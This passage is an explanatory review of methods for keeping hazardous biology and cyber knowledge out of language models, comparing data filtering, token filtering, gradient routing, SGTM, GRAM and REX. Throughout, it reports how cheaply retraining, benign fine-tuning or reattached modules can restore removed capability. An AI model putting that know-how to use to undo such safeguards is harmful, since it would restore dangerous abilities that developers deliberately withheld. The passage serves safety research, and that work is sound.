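Unlearning aims to imitate a model that was never trained on documents about the hazardous subject. Developers who filter the training data try to build that model directly by leaving those documents out of the corpus, so nobody has to find the knowledge in the weights later. But the developers have to decide which of several hundred million documents to leave out, and if they release the model's weights, anyone who has those documents can train the model on them.

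### A keyword list and a classifier

The largest open test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Running a classifier on every document would have been expensive, so they put a cheaper test in front of it:

1. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched the corpus for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining data, stayed in without further checks.
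2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to be hazardous. Documents above a chosen threshold were left out.

The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes everything that the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.36% of those in the annealing data, a smaller selection of instructive and specialised text that the models trained on last. The "weak" filter treats the main data the same way but uses the classifier on the annealing data, where it removed 4.96% of documents because the classifier cleared nearly half of those the keyword list had flagged.

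A filter's precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, and its recall is the share of hazardous documents that it removes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents are hazardous, and that a filter removes 223 documents, including 98 of the hazardous ones. Its recall is 98%, because it missed two hazardous documents, and its precision is 98/223, or 44%, because it also removed 125 harmless ones. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more hazardous documents but also remove more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little.

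Kandpal and colleagues' results on rare facts suggest why a filter can work without perfect recall. If 500 documents mention a fact and the filter misses 2% of them, ten remain, and BLOOM-176B got most questions about facts that rare wrong. This estimate is optimistic because larger models need fewer repetitions and misses are unlikely to be random. For example, the keyword list could miss several documents that describe the same technique in unusual terms.

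### What the filtered models could not do

WMDP's biology questions are a poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the unfiltered model was trained only until it scored about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test that, like Shone and Dunlap's, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer, with no lettered options in the prompt.

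On the second test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. So plausible wording alone probably doesn't explain why so many of Shone and Dunlap's unlearned models did well without the letters, although those models were tested on cybersecurity questions that were selected differently.

On the 868 multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from WMDP's biology forget set, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were more resistant than the others to nearly every attack. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if circuit breaking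 hides knowledge and filtering prevents a model from acquiring it.

The filter's keywords and the retraining text both came from the forget set of WMDP, the benchmark used for the tests. The filter wouldn't have this advantage in practice, and hazardous biology outside WMDP's subjects may have passed through it more easily.

O'Brien and colleagues also went beyond filtering and tried to teach the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the results into the annealing data. The models then seemed to regain knowledge slightly more slowly when retrained, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology writing made the models better at guessing.

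In *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers also trained classifiers to find whole documents on dangerous subjects, in their case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite both this work and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering documents effectively suppresses such knowledge.

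### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. If it targets medical knowledge and a soup recipe contains the sentence "My grandmother, who took warfarin, bruised easily but cooked every day," the filter must either discard the recipe or keep the medical information. Even small amounts of unfiltered text can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French, although its training documents were in English with only occasional scraps of French.

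They therefore label each token separately and compare two ways of treating the unwanted ones. With loss masking, the model minimises

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other. The model still reads "warfarin" but gets no training in predicting it. This leaves a gap. If the classifier marks only "warfarin", the model still trains on predicting "bruised easily" after it, and may learn the connection that way. With removal, the program also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word. The cost is that the surrounding text becomes less coherent.

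Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology for the neighbouring knowledge to keep, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. With 521-million-parameter models, they varied the share of tokens removed between 3% and 50%. When both methods harmed medical prediction equally, token filtering consistently harmed biology less than document filtering did.

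Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown, which measures how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Training compute for these models grows roughly with the square of their size, so a 30-fold slowdown makes the large model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 21 million parameters, a third the size of the smallest model in the study. The 7,000-fold figure therefore probably depends on extending a trend line past the models they trained, but the gap between the two slowdowns is too wide for this to change the ranking of the two methods.

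Prediction loss could make a method that works by altering the loss look better than it is, so the evaluation also covered the models' answers. Filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing or entrance exams. Token-filtered models answered health questions correctly in their own words about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a smaller effect. Filtering barely worsened answers to ordinary requests. Token filtering was also ten times more resistant to hostile retraining than a leading unlearning method.

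Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The opposite could have happened, because a larger model might have learned more from the few passages the filter missed.

Training a model to refuse medical questions also worked, and token-filtered models generalised from this training better than the unfiltered model. Earlier experiments with toxic text had suggested the opposite, because models trained on little of it were harder to steer away from it. Refusing a medical question may require less knowledge than recognising an insult, since a model only has to identify the subject, and the biology left in the corpus could be enough for that.

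Labelling every token by hand would be impossible, so Rathi and Radford used sparse autoencoders to produce the first labels and then trained a low-compute classifier to reproduce them. Classifier errors made filtering less effective, but with enough pretraining compute, even a poor classifier worked well once they lowered its threshold to remove more tokens. They also found that token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, could improve on the weak labels used to train them.

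### Eighty dollars to undo a filter

Biological models allow filtering to be tested under different conditions. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and developers usually publish its weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. The researchers trained models of the ESM-2 design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a protein database with and without viral proteins. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest one they trained with removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries. Labelling was much easier than with text because the database records which organism each protein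 comes from.

The filter worked as intended. One test compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements of their effects. Without the filter, the rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, but it rose by only 0.071 when viral proteins were filtered out of the training data. For other proteins, the gain was 0.23 with or without the filter.

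The damage was very uneven, though. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's drop in performance at predicting viral sequences. On the mutation test, the correlation for influenza's family fell by just 0.018. Filtering can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have had, and the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. An average score across viral proteins is therefore a poor guide to a model's ability with a particular pathogen.

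Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. Even the largest model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart for $47 to $79 of computing. They conclude that filtering is not durable against someone with modest resources and the relevant data, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Putting the two retraining runs side by side makes the conflict look much smaller:

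| | Language model | Largest protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Retraining tokens | 305 million | up to 1.4 billion |
| Retraining compute | about 13 exaFLOPs | 14–24 exaFLOPs |
| Price | about $50 | $47–79 |

An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The 13 exaFLOPs are an estimate from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the $50 is Maiwald and colleagues' own estimate for one full retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance*. The protein model received more than four times as many tokens and at least as much compute, so its filtering was not easier to undo.

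The two groups judge similar amounts of effort by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with unlearning and circuit breaking, and by that standard it is more than ten times as strong. Maiwald and colleagues ask whether the filtered model can match the unfiltered one, and how much effort that takes. *Deep Ignorance* describes 10,000 steps of training as an attack that its models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues describe the same 10,000 steps as about what it takes to recover the lost performance. The attack stopped at that point, so it doesn't show how the models would have fared with more training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand.

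The more important difference is access to the missing data. Most viral protein sequences are public, and Maiwald and colleagues' estimate excludes the cost of finding them. For weapons-related text, finding the data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that building WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and that material with real hazardous detail could be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. Nobody has yet measured how good a collection an attacker would need. *Deep Ignorance* gave its attackers a ready-made collection, so its result doesn't account for the difficulty of assembling one.

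Larger models also cost more to retrain. Retraining a protein model with 300 billion parameters on the same number of tokens would cost about $8,000, and the trend in the study suggests that it would need more tokens than smaller models. That cost would deter a curious student but not a well-funded group. The estimate for each model size comes from a single training run.

Harmless retraining also had a different effect here than in *Deep Ignorance*. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, and stayed ahead by 0.091. The harmless text in *Deep Ignorance* came from Wikipedia and had little to do with the biology questions. Fine-tuning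 on a closely related task is a harder test of filtering, and it is a common reason to download an open model.

Filtering has also shown limits in other biological models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can in some cases quickly restore what a filter left out, and that simple classifiers may find useful signals in a filtered model's internal states even without fine-tuning. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that fine-tuning on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses partly restored the missing abilities. GovAI concludes that filtering slows attackers down without stopping them. It notes that such retraining has historically taken time and skill,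 though coding agents can now supply some of that skill.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, a 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families and learned little about them from the rest. Restricting access to the sequences of a few families could therefore have a real effect, provided that those sequences weren't already public.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

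In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not extend the frontier of hacking ability. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company published the weights in early November.

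Moonshot AI removed security material late in training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. According to Moonshot's account, as summarised by the commentator Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed hacking ability rising as post-training expanded. It traced the rise to security content in the mid-training data (*Deep Ignorance* calls this stage annealing) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both but kept general coding tasks. The Reuters reporter Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, also mentions the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments. Neither account describes a new pretraining run without such material, so K3.1 Pro probably still has whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining.

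Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Further training without the filter therefore added 57.2 points, and the filter prevented 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain apparently came from training that the filter did not remove.

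This effect is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and the late stage is only one likely reason. Writing an exploit depends heavily on reading code, forming a plan and testing it, and a developer who wants a good coding model can't filter out those skills. Moonshot's test also provides the code that contains the flaw, whereas WMDP's biology questions mostly test recall of particular facts.

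The result may still be adequate by Moonshot's own standard. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the release did not give people a stronger hacking model than they could already download. But the released model can still hack, since it solves four in five of these tasks.

### Knowledge in the prompt and lost biology

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models fail even with the abstract, because it disrupts their processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. The two methods therefore complement each other, and filtered models with circuit breaking were also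 more resistant to prompts that contained example questions and answers. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

A filtered model can still use hazardous documents that an attacker gives it, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds less in this case, because someone who can search for a document can also read it. That argument is stronger for a single fact than for a laboratory procedure, where a capable model could combine several papers and explain why a step had failed. The developer of a closed model could also put this ability to good use by letting only trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive papers.

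Filtering also has a disadvantage for legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability, including on tests of school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because the questions overlap too much with WMDP. This is reasonable for measuring unrelated knowledge, but among harmless subjects, these are the ones the filter is most likely to damage. A keyword list that removes one document in twelve must also discard a good deal of ordinary text about medicine and public health.

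Better classifiers and token filtering can reduce this loss but not eliminate it, because some knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses. A researcher designing a vaccine and a person trying to make a virus more dangerous both want to know how a mutation affects a viral protein. Developers have to decide before training whether to filter out that knowledge for both of them, and changing the decision later means training the model again.

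## Confining hazardous knowledge to parts that can be removed

Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it, and a whole hazardous subject is probably harder to locate in a trained model than a single fact. A developer can avoid the search by reserving some parameters for the subject before training, letting hazardous text change mainly those parameters, and deleting them at the end. Unlike filtering, this approach still trains the model on the hazardous text, so the developer can also keep a version with those parameters intact to help a vaccine laboratory with virology.

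### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any token can change any parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added masks that limit which parameters a given token can change. For an activation a and a mask m, the network computes

a′ = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the model's prediction. With m = 1, the token trains the weights that produce a as usual, and with m = 0, it leaves them unchanged.

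Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in which predictions of the word "California" could write to only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the masks had not applied to those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, and later deleted those neurons. At first, the deletion raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on the biology texts in WMDP's forget set (by 1.69). After a short repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.03 higher on web text and 0.18 higher on the biology texts. The 0.18 increase raises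 perplexity by about 20%, so the removal was real but modest. The increase was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, which suggests that the neurons had absorbed more of the subject than those words.

Researchers compared routing with filtering on children's stories, using every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as the forget set. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of the targeted knowledge than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories. Filtering was the most resistant to retraining when they labelled all of them. The case for routing depends heavily on how many hazardous documents a filter would miss.

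### SGTM, step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a small share of every transformer block. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. The developer sorts the corpus into text that is confidently hazardous, text that is confidently harmless, and unlabelled text, which includes everything uncertain. Each kind has its own training rule:

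| Text | Forward pass | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Whole model | Change | Stay fixed |
| Harmless | Reserved weights set to zero | Stay fixed | Change |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Change | Change |

For hazardous text, the program computes all the gradients as usual, then sets the gradients of all but the reserved weights to zero before the update. For harmless text, it switches off the reserved weights during prediction, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. This should limit general damage like that caused by deletion in the virology experiment. When training ends, the program permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

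SGTM masks the gradients of weights, whereas the original method masked those of activations. Masking an activation's gradient also stops it from passing to earlier layers, which disrupts learning in the weights that are supposed to change. The original method also still let hazardous text change the output matrices of the masked layers.

### Why unlabelled text tends to gather in the same place

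No mask applies to unlabelled text, so a hazardous document that the classifier missed could in principle change the whole model. What limits this is how MLP neurons learn. Each neuron adds its column to the layer's output in proportion to its activation, so the gradient for column wᵢ is

∂L/∂wᵢ = kᵢ · ∂L/∂v

where kᵢ is the neuron's activation and v is the layer's output. Suppose that an unlabelled page about enzymes gives a reserved neuron an activation of 2 and an ordinary neuron an activation of 0.1. The reserved neuron's column then gets a gradient 20 times as large. Common optimisers rescale gradients, so the actual updates will differ by another factor.

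Training on labelled biology text has already made the reserved neurons respond to biology, so they have a head start in learning from unlabelled biology text. They also help to predict that text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. Cloud and colleagues explain absorption in much the same way. They point out that it did not occur in DEMix, an older design in which each domain has its own module and only one module per layer is active at a time. When a DEMix model processes an unlabelled hazardous document, the module for hazardous text is switched off, so it can't absorb anything from the document.

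Shilov and colleagues tested the explanation on a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. With all masks off, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, relative to the weights' size. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, so gradient size alone doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish remained in them.

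They also measured leakage, which is how much the part of the model that remains after deletion learns from unlabelled text. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

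Spanish and English are much easier to tell apart than hazardous and ordinary biology, so leakage could be far higher with real hazardous text. The measurement may also be too favourable, because deleting weights can give relevant words artificially low probabilities. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments but not in this one.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

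In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled the articles, and those labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model could predict the text equally well with 1% of the training compute. For relearning, they trained the models on biology until they matched the model trained on everything:

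| Method | Penalty on biology | On related subjects | On general knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

The filters' negative penalties arise because the models trained for the same number of steps and spent the freed time on other subjects.

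SGTM took seven times as much relearning as RMU, which is good evidence that it removes knowledge instead of hiding it. Its advantage over filtering is less clear. Relearning took about the same amount of text as after filtering, and when Shilov and colleagues compared models that were equally good at general knowledge, SGTM's removal was about as durable as the weak filter's. SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first, so some of the removal was probably superficial. SGTM did remove more biology than the strict filter while doing less damage to medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A developer who cares more about those subjects than about the last few percentage points of removal might still prefer the weak filter.

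The model was also poor at biology *before* the deletion, with a penalty of 85%, because so few parameters could learn from biology text. Even without the deletion, it would be of little use to a vaccine laboratory. Loosening the masks and enlarging the reserved part cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, but also lowered the penalty after deletion to 88%.

### GRAM: one model with several capability profiles

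Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, made the full version a goal in its own right. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive domain to every MLP layer. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the large core MLP, which is always on, and each m is 1 if the developer switches its module on and 0 if not. With modules for virology and cybersecurity, one set of weights can serve a biologist with the virology module on, a security researcher with the cybersecurity module on, and the public with both off.

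During training on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the text, while the core and other shared parameters learn from it only some of the time. Letting them learn from it more often makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the core. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account of the work, says the general weights are frozen during this training, but in the main experiment they were frozen only about half the time. During training on general text, the training program occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without it.

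The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models for comparison, one without any of these domains and four with one domain each. A single GRAM model closely matched all five with a fifth of their combined training compute. Its four modules also worked together when several were on, although they were never all on at once during training, so the model has 16 possible profiles.

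An attacker with about half a million tokens of text on the removed subject recovered little more knowledge from GRAM than from the filtered models. The same attack mostly reversed MaxEnt, the unlearning method. The attack was mild compared with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who retrained their filtered models on about 600 times as many tokens.

A simpler method, which did almost as well as GRAM, is to train a model on filtered data and then train a separate LoRA adapter for each sensitive domain. The adapters interfered with one another when several were on, but they work with existing tools, so they may be the easier choice for a developer who needs only one at a time. GRAM also did better when the researchers hid half the labels. They measured how much each model still knew about the removed subjects as the fraction of an ordinary training run that would give the same loss, which was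 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters.

GRAM worked about as well as filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal improved with size relative to a model trained on everything. Roland and colleagues note in their blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The attack used half a million tokens at every model size, even though the training sets grew, which partly explains why larger models resisted it better. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied routing to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but during post-training and to remove cheating on tasks, not knowledge.

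A separate module for every source would be impractical if a developer wanted to be able to remove any one of millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead gave each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in every layer. Another 500 neurons were shared by all articles. Each pool neuron is active for only about one article in 80, so other articles seldom disturb what it has learned. Facts found in only one article are therefore stored first in that article's neurons, while facts found in many articles are stored in the shared neurons. Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts unique to it and preserved the others. The method would therefore preserve hazardous knowledge that many papers describe, unless the developer treated the whole subject as one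 source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books.

### REX: moving knowledge in a finished model

All these methods require pretraining from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start with a finished mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router scores the many small MLPs, or experts, for each token, and only the K experts with the highest scores process it:

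y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the top K experts

Here x is the token's vector and gᵢ is the weight the router gives to expert Eᵢ. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three models in the study, has 256 experts in each of 40 layers and uses eight of them per token, plus one that is always active. A developer can add or delete experts without redesigning the rest of the network. The method, called REX, uses this property in five steps.

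**Expansion.** A program counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two. An expert that handles 15% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones is a better candidate than one that handles 40% of both. The program also scales down the original experts, by half for biology in Qwen3.5, because at full strength they would compete with the copies for hazardous text. Deleting them would badly damage the model.

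**Masking** lets hazardous text update only the new experts and general text update only the old ones. The router can't choose the new experts for general text. Attention and other shared parameters stay fixed.

**Routing losses.** Two extra terms train the router. One grows if the new experts receive less than 75% of the routing weight on hazardous text, or more than 2% on general text. The other applies to general text and compares the highest score of any new expert, h_max, with the lowest score that still gets an old expert chosen, s_K:

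rank loss = average of max(0, 0.1 − (s_K − h_max))

It is zero once every new expert is at least 0.1 below the cut-off. The second term is needed because an expert can have a small weight and still be among the eight that the router picks. Across the three models, the new experts' share of the routing weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

**Excision.** The program deletes the new experts and their part of the router.

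**Cleanup.** A light round of RMU then works on the hazardous knowledge that remains.

The term "relocation" overstates what happened in some cases. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology in Qwen3.5, the settings kept the copied experts fixed, so they could not learn anything new. The program copied the knowledge and then trained the router to use the copies, while the original experts lost some of their knowledge.

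The biology results for Qwen3.5 also show that much of the knowledge was stored outside the new experts. After the routing training, with those experts still attached, the model answered 81.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Excision lowered this to 62.9%, and cleanup to 32.4%. Applying RMU with the same settings to the original model left it at 41.6%. Deleting random experts, which was tested on another of the models, hardly changed the score, so the choice of experts matters.

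### Fine-tuning with and without the experts

The reason to use REX is what happens when training continues. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each version of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed life-science material:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned after excision | 32.4% | 63.0% |
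| REX, fine-tuned with the experts attached, then excised | 32.4% | 42.8% |

RMU was the best of the nine rival methods before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, NPO was slightly lower than RMU, at 76.0%, but only because it had removed little knowledge, none of which returned.

The 42.8% applies when a developer reattaches the new experts for post-training and deletes them before release. Jin and colleagues argue that updates related to biology go mainly into the new experts and are deleted with them. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the 63.0% is more relevant to them. In that case, ordinary fine-tuning with no biology in it restored more than half of the accuracy above guessing that REX had removed. This is still better than RMU, but much worse than the result O'Brien and colleagues found for filtered models, whose scores did not change after retraining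 on Wikipedia. Someone trying to recover the knowledge would also train on biology.

The rebound varied between models. With the experts attached, the biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% in Intern-S2 but only from 33.6% to 41.3% in Gemma 4. Qwen3.5's cybersecurity score stayed close to chance, at 27.3%.

The deletion also removed legitimate biology, which makes the model much worse for a medical student. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while it lost less than three points on the other subjects. Jin and colleagues present this as evidence that REX removes knowledge more deeply than RMU.

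### Labels, scale and the full version

Absorption helps most when the labels miss documents at random, as in the GRAM test. A real classifier's misses are less random. If no labelled document resembles the missed ones, the reserved parameters will not have already learned related knowledge, and the shared parameters could store the missed knowledge instead. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question, along with how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant without undoing the separation.

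The pretraining methods also remain unproven on large models that can carry out long tasks. SGTM's models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, and the GRAM experiments measured prediction loss, not whether a model could help with a laboratory procedure. REX used much larger models, but it took its hazardous text from WMDP's forget set, so its results may not generalize to other hazardous material.

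Deleting a module, like filtering, doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out the missing knowledge. One reply was that supplying a model with large amounts of virology costs more than using a model that has already learned it, and that the developer of a closed model can monitor what users supply. Developers can't monitor this when users run an open-weight model themselves, so the added cost is the only one of these two obstacles that still applies.

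For a closed model, removable modules could make access rules more precise. According to Roland and colleagues, current tiered access applies to whole models and accounts, so a user gets either the full model or a weaker one. A virology module would let a developer grant a vetted laboratory access to just that capability. Someone would still have to vet the laboratories. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production Claude model.

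With an open-weight model, the developer would publish the reduced version and keep the modules private. In the REX results, putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, although they make up only about 3% of the experts in each layer. If those experts leaked, someone could use them to undo nearly all of the removal without retraining. Filtering the training data creates no module that could leak, so a developer who has good labels and doesn't need the full version has little reason to choose a removable module instead.
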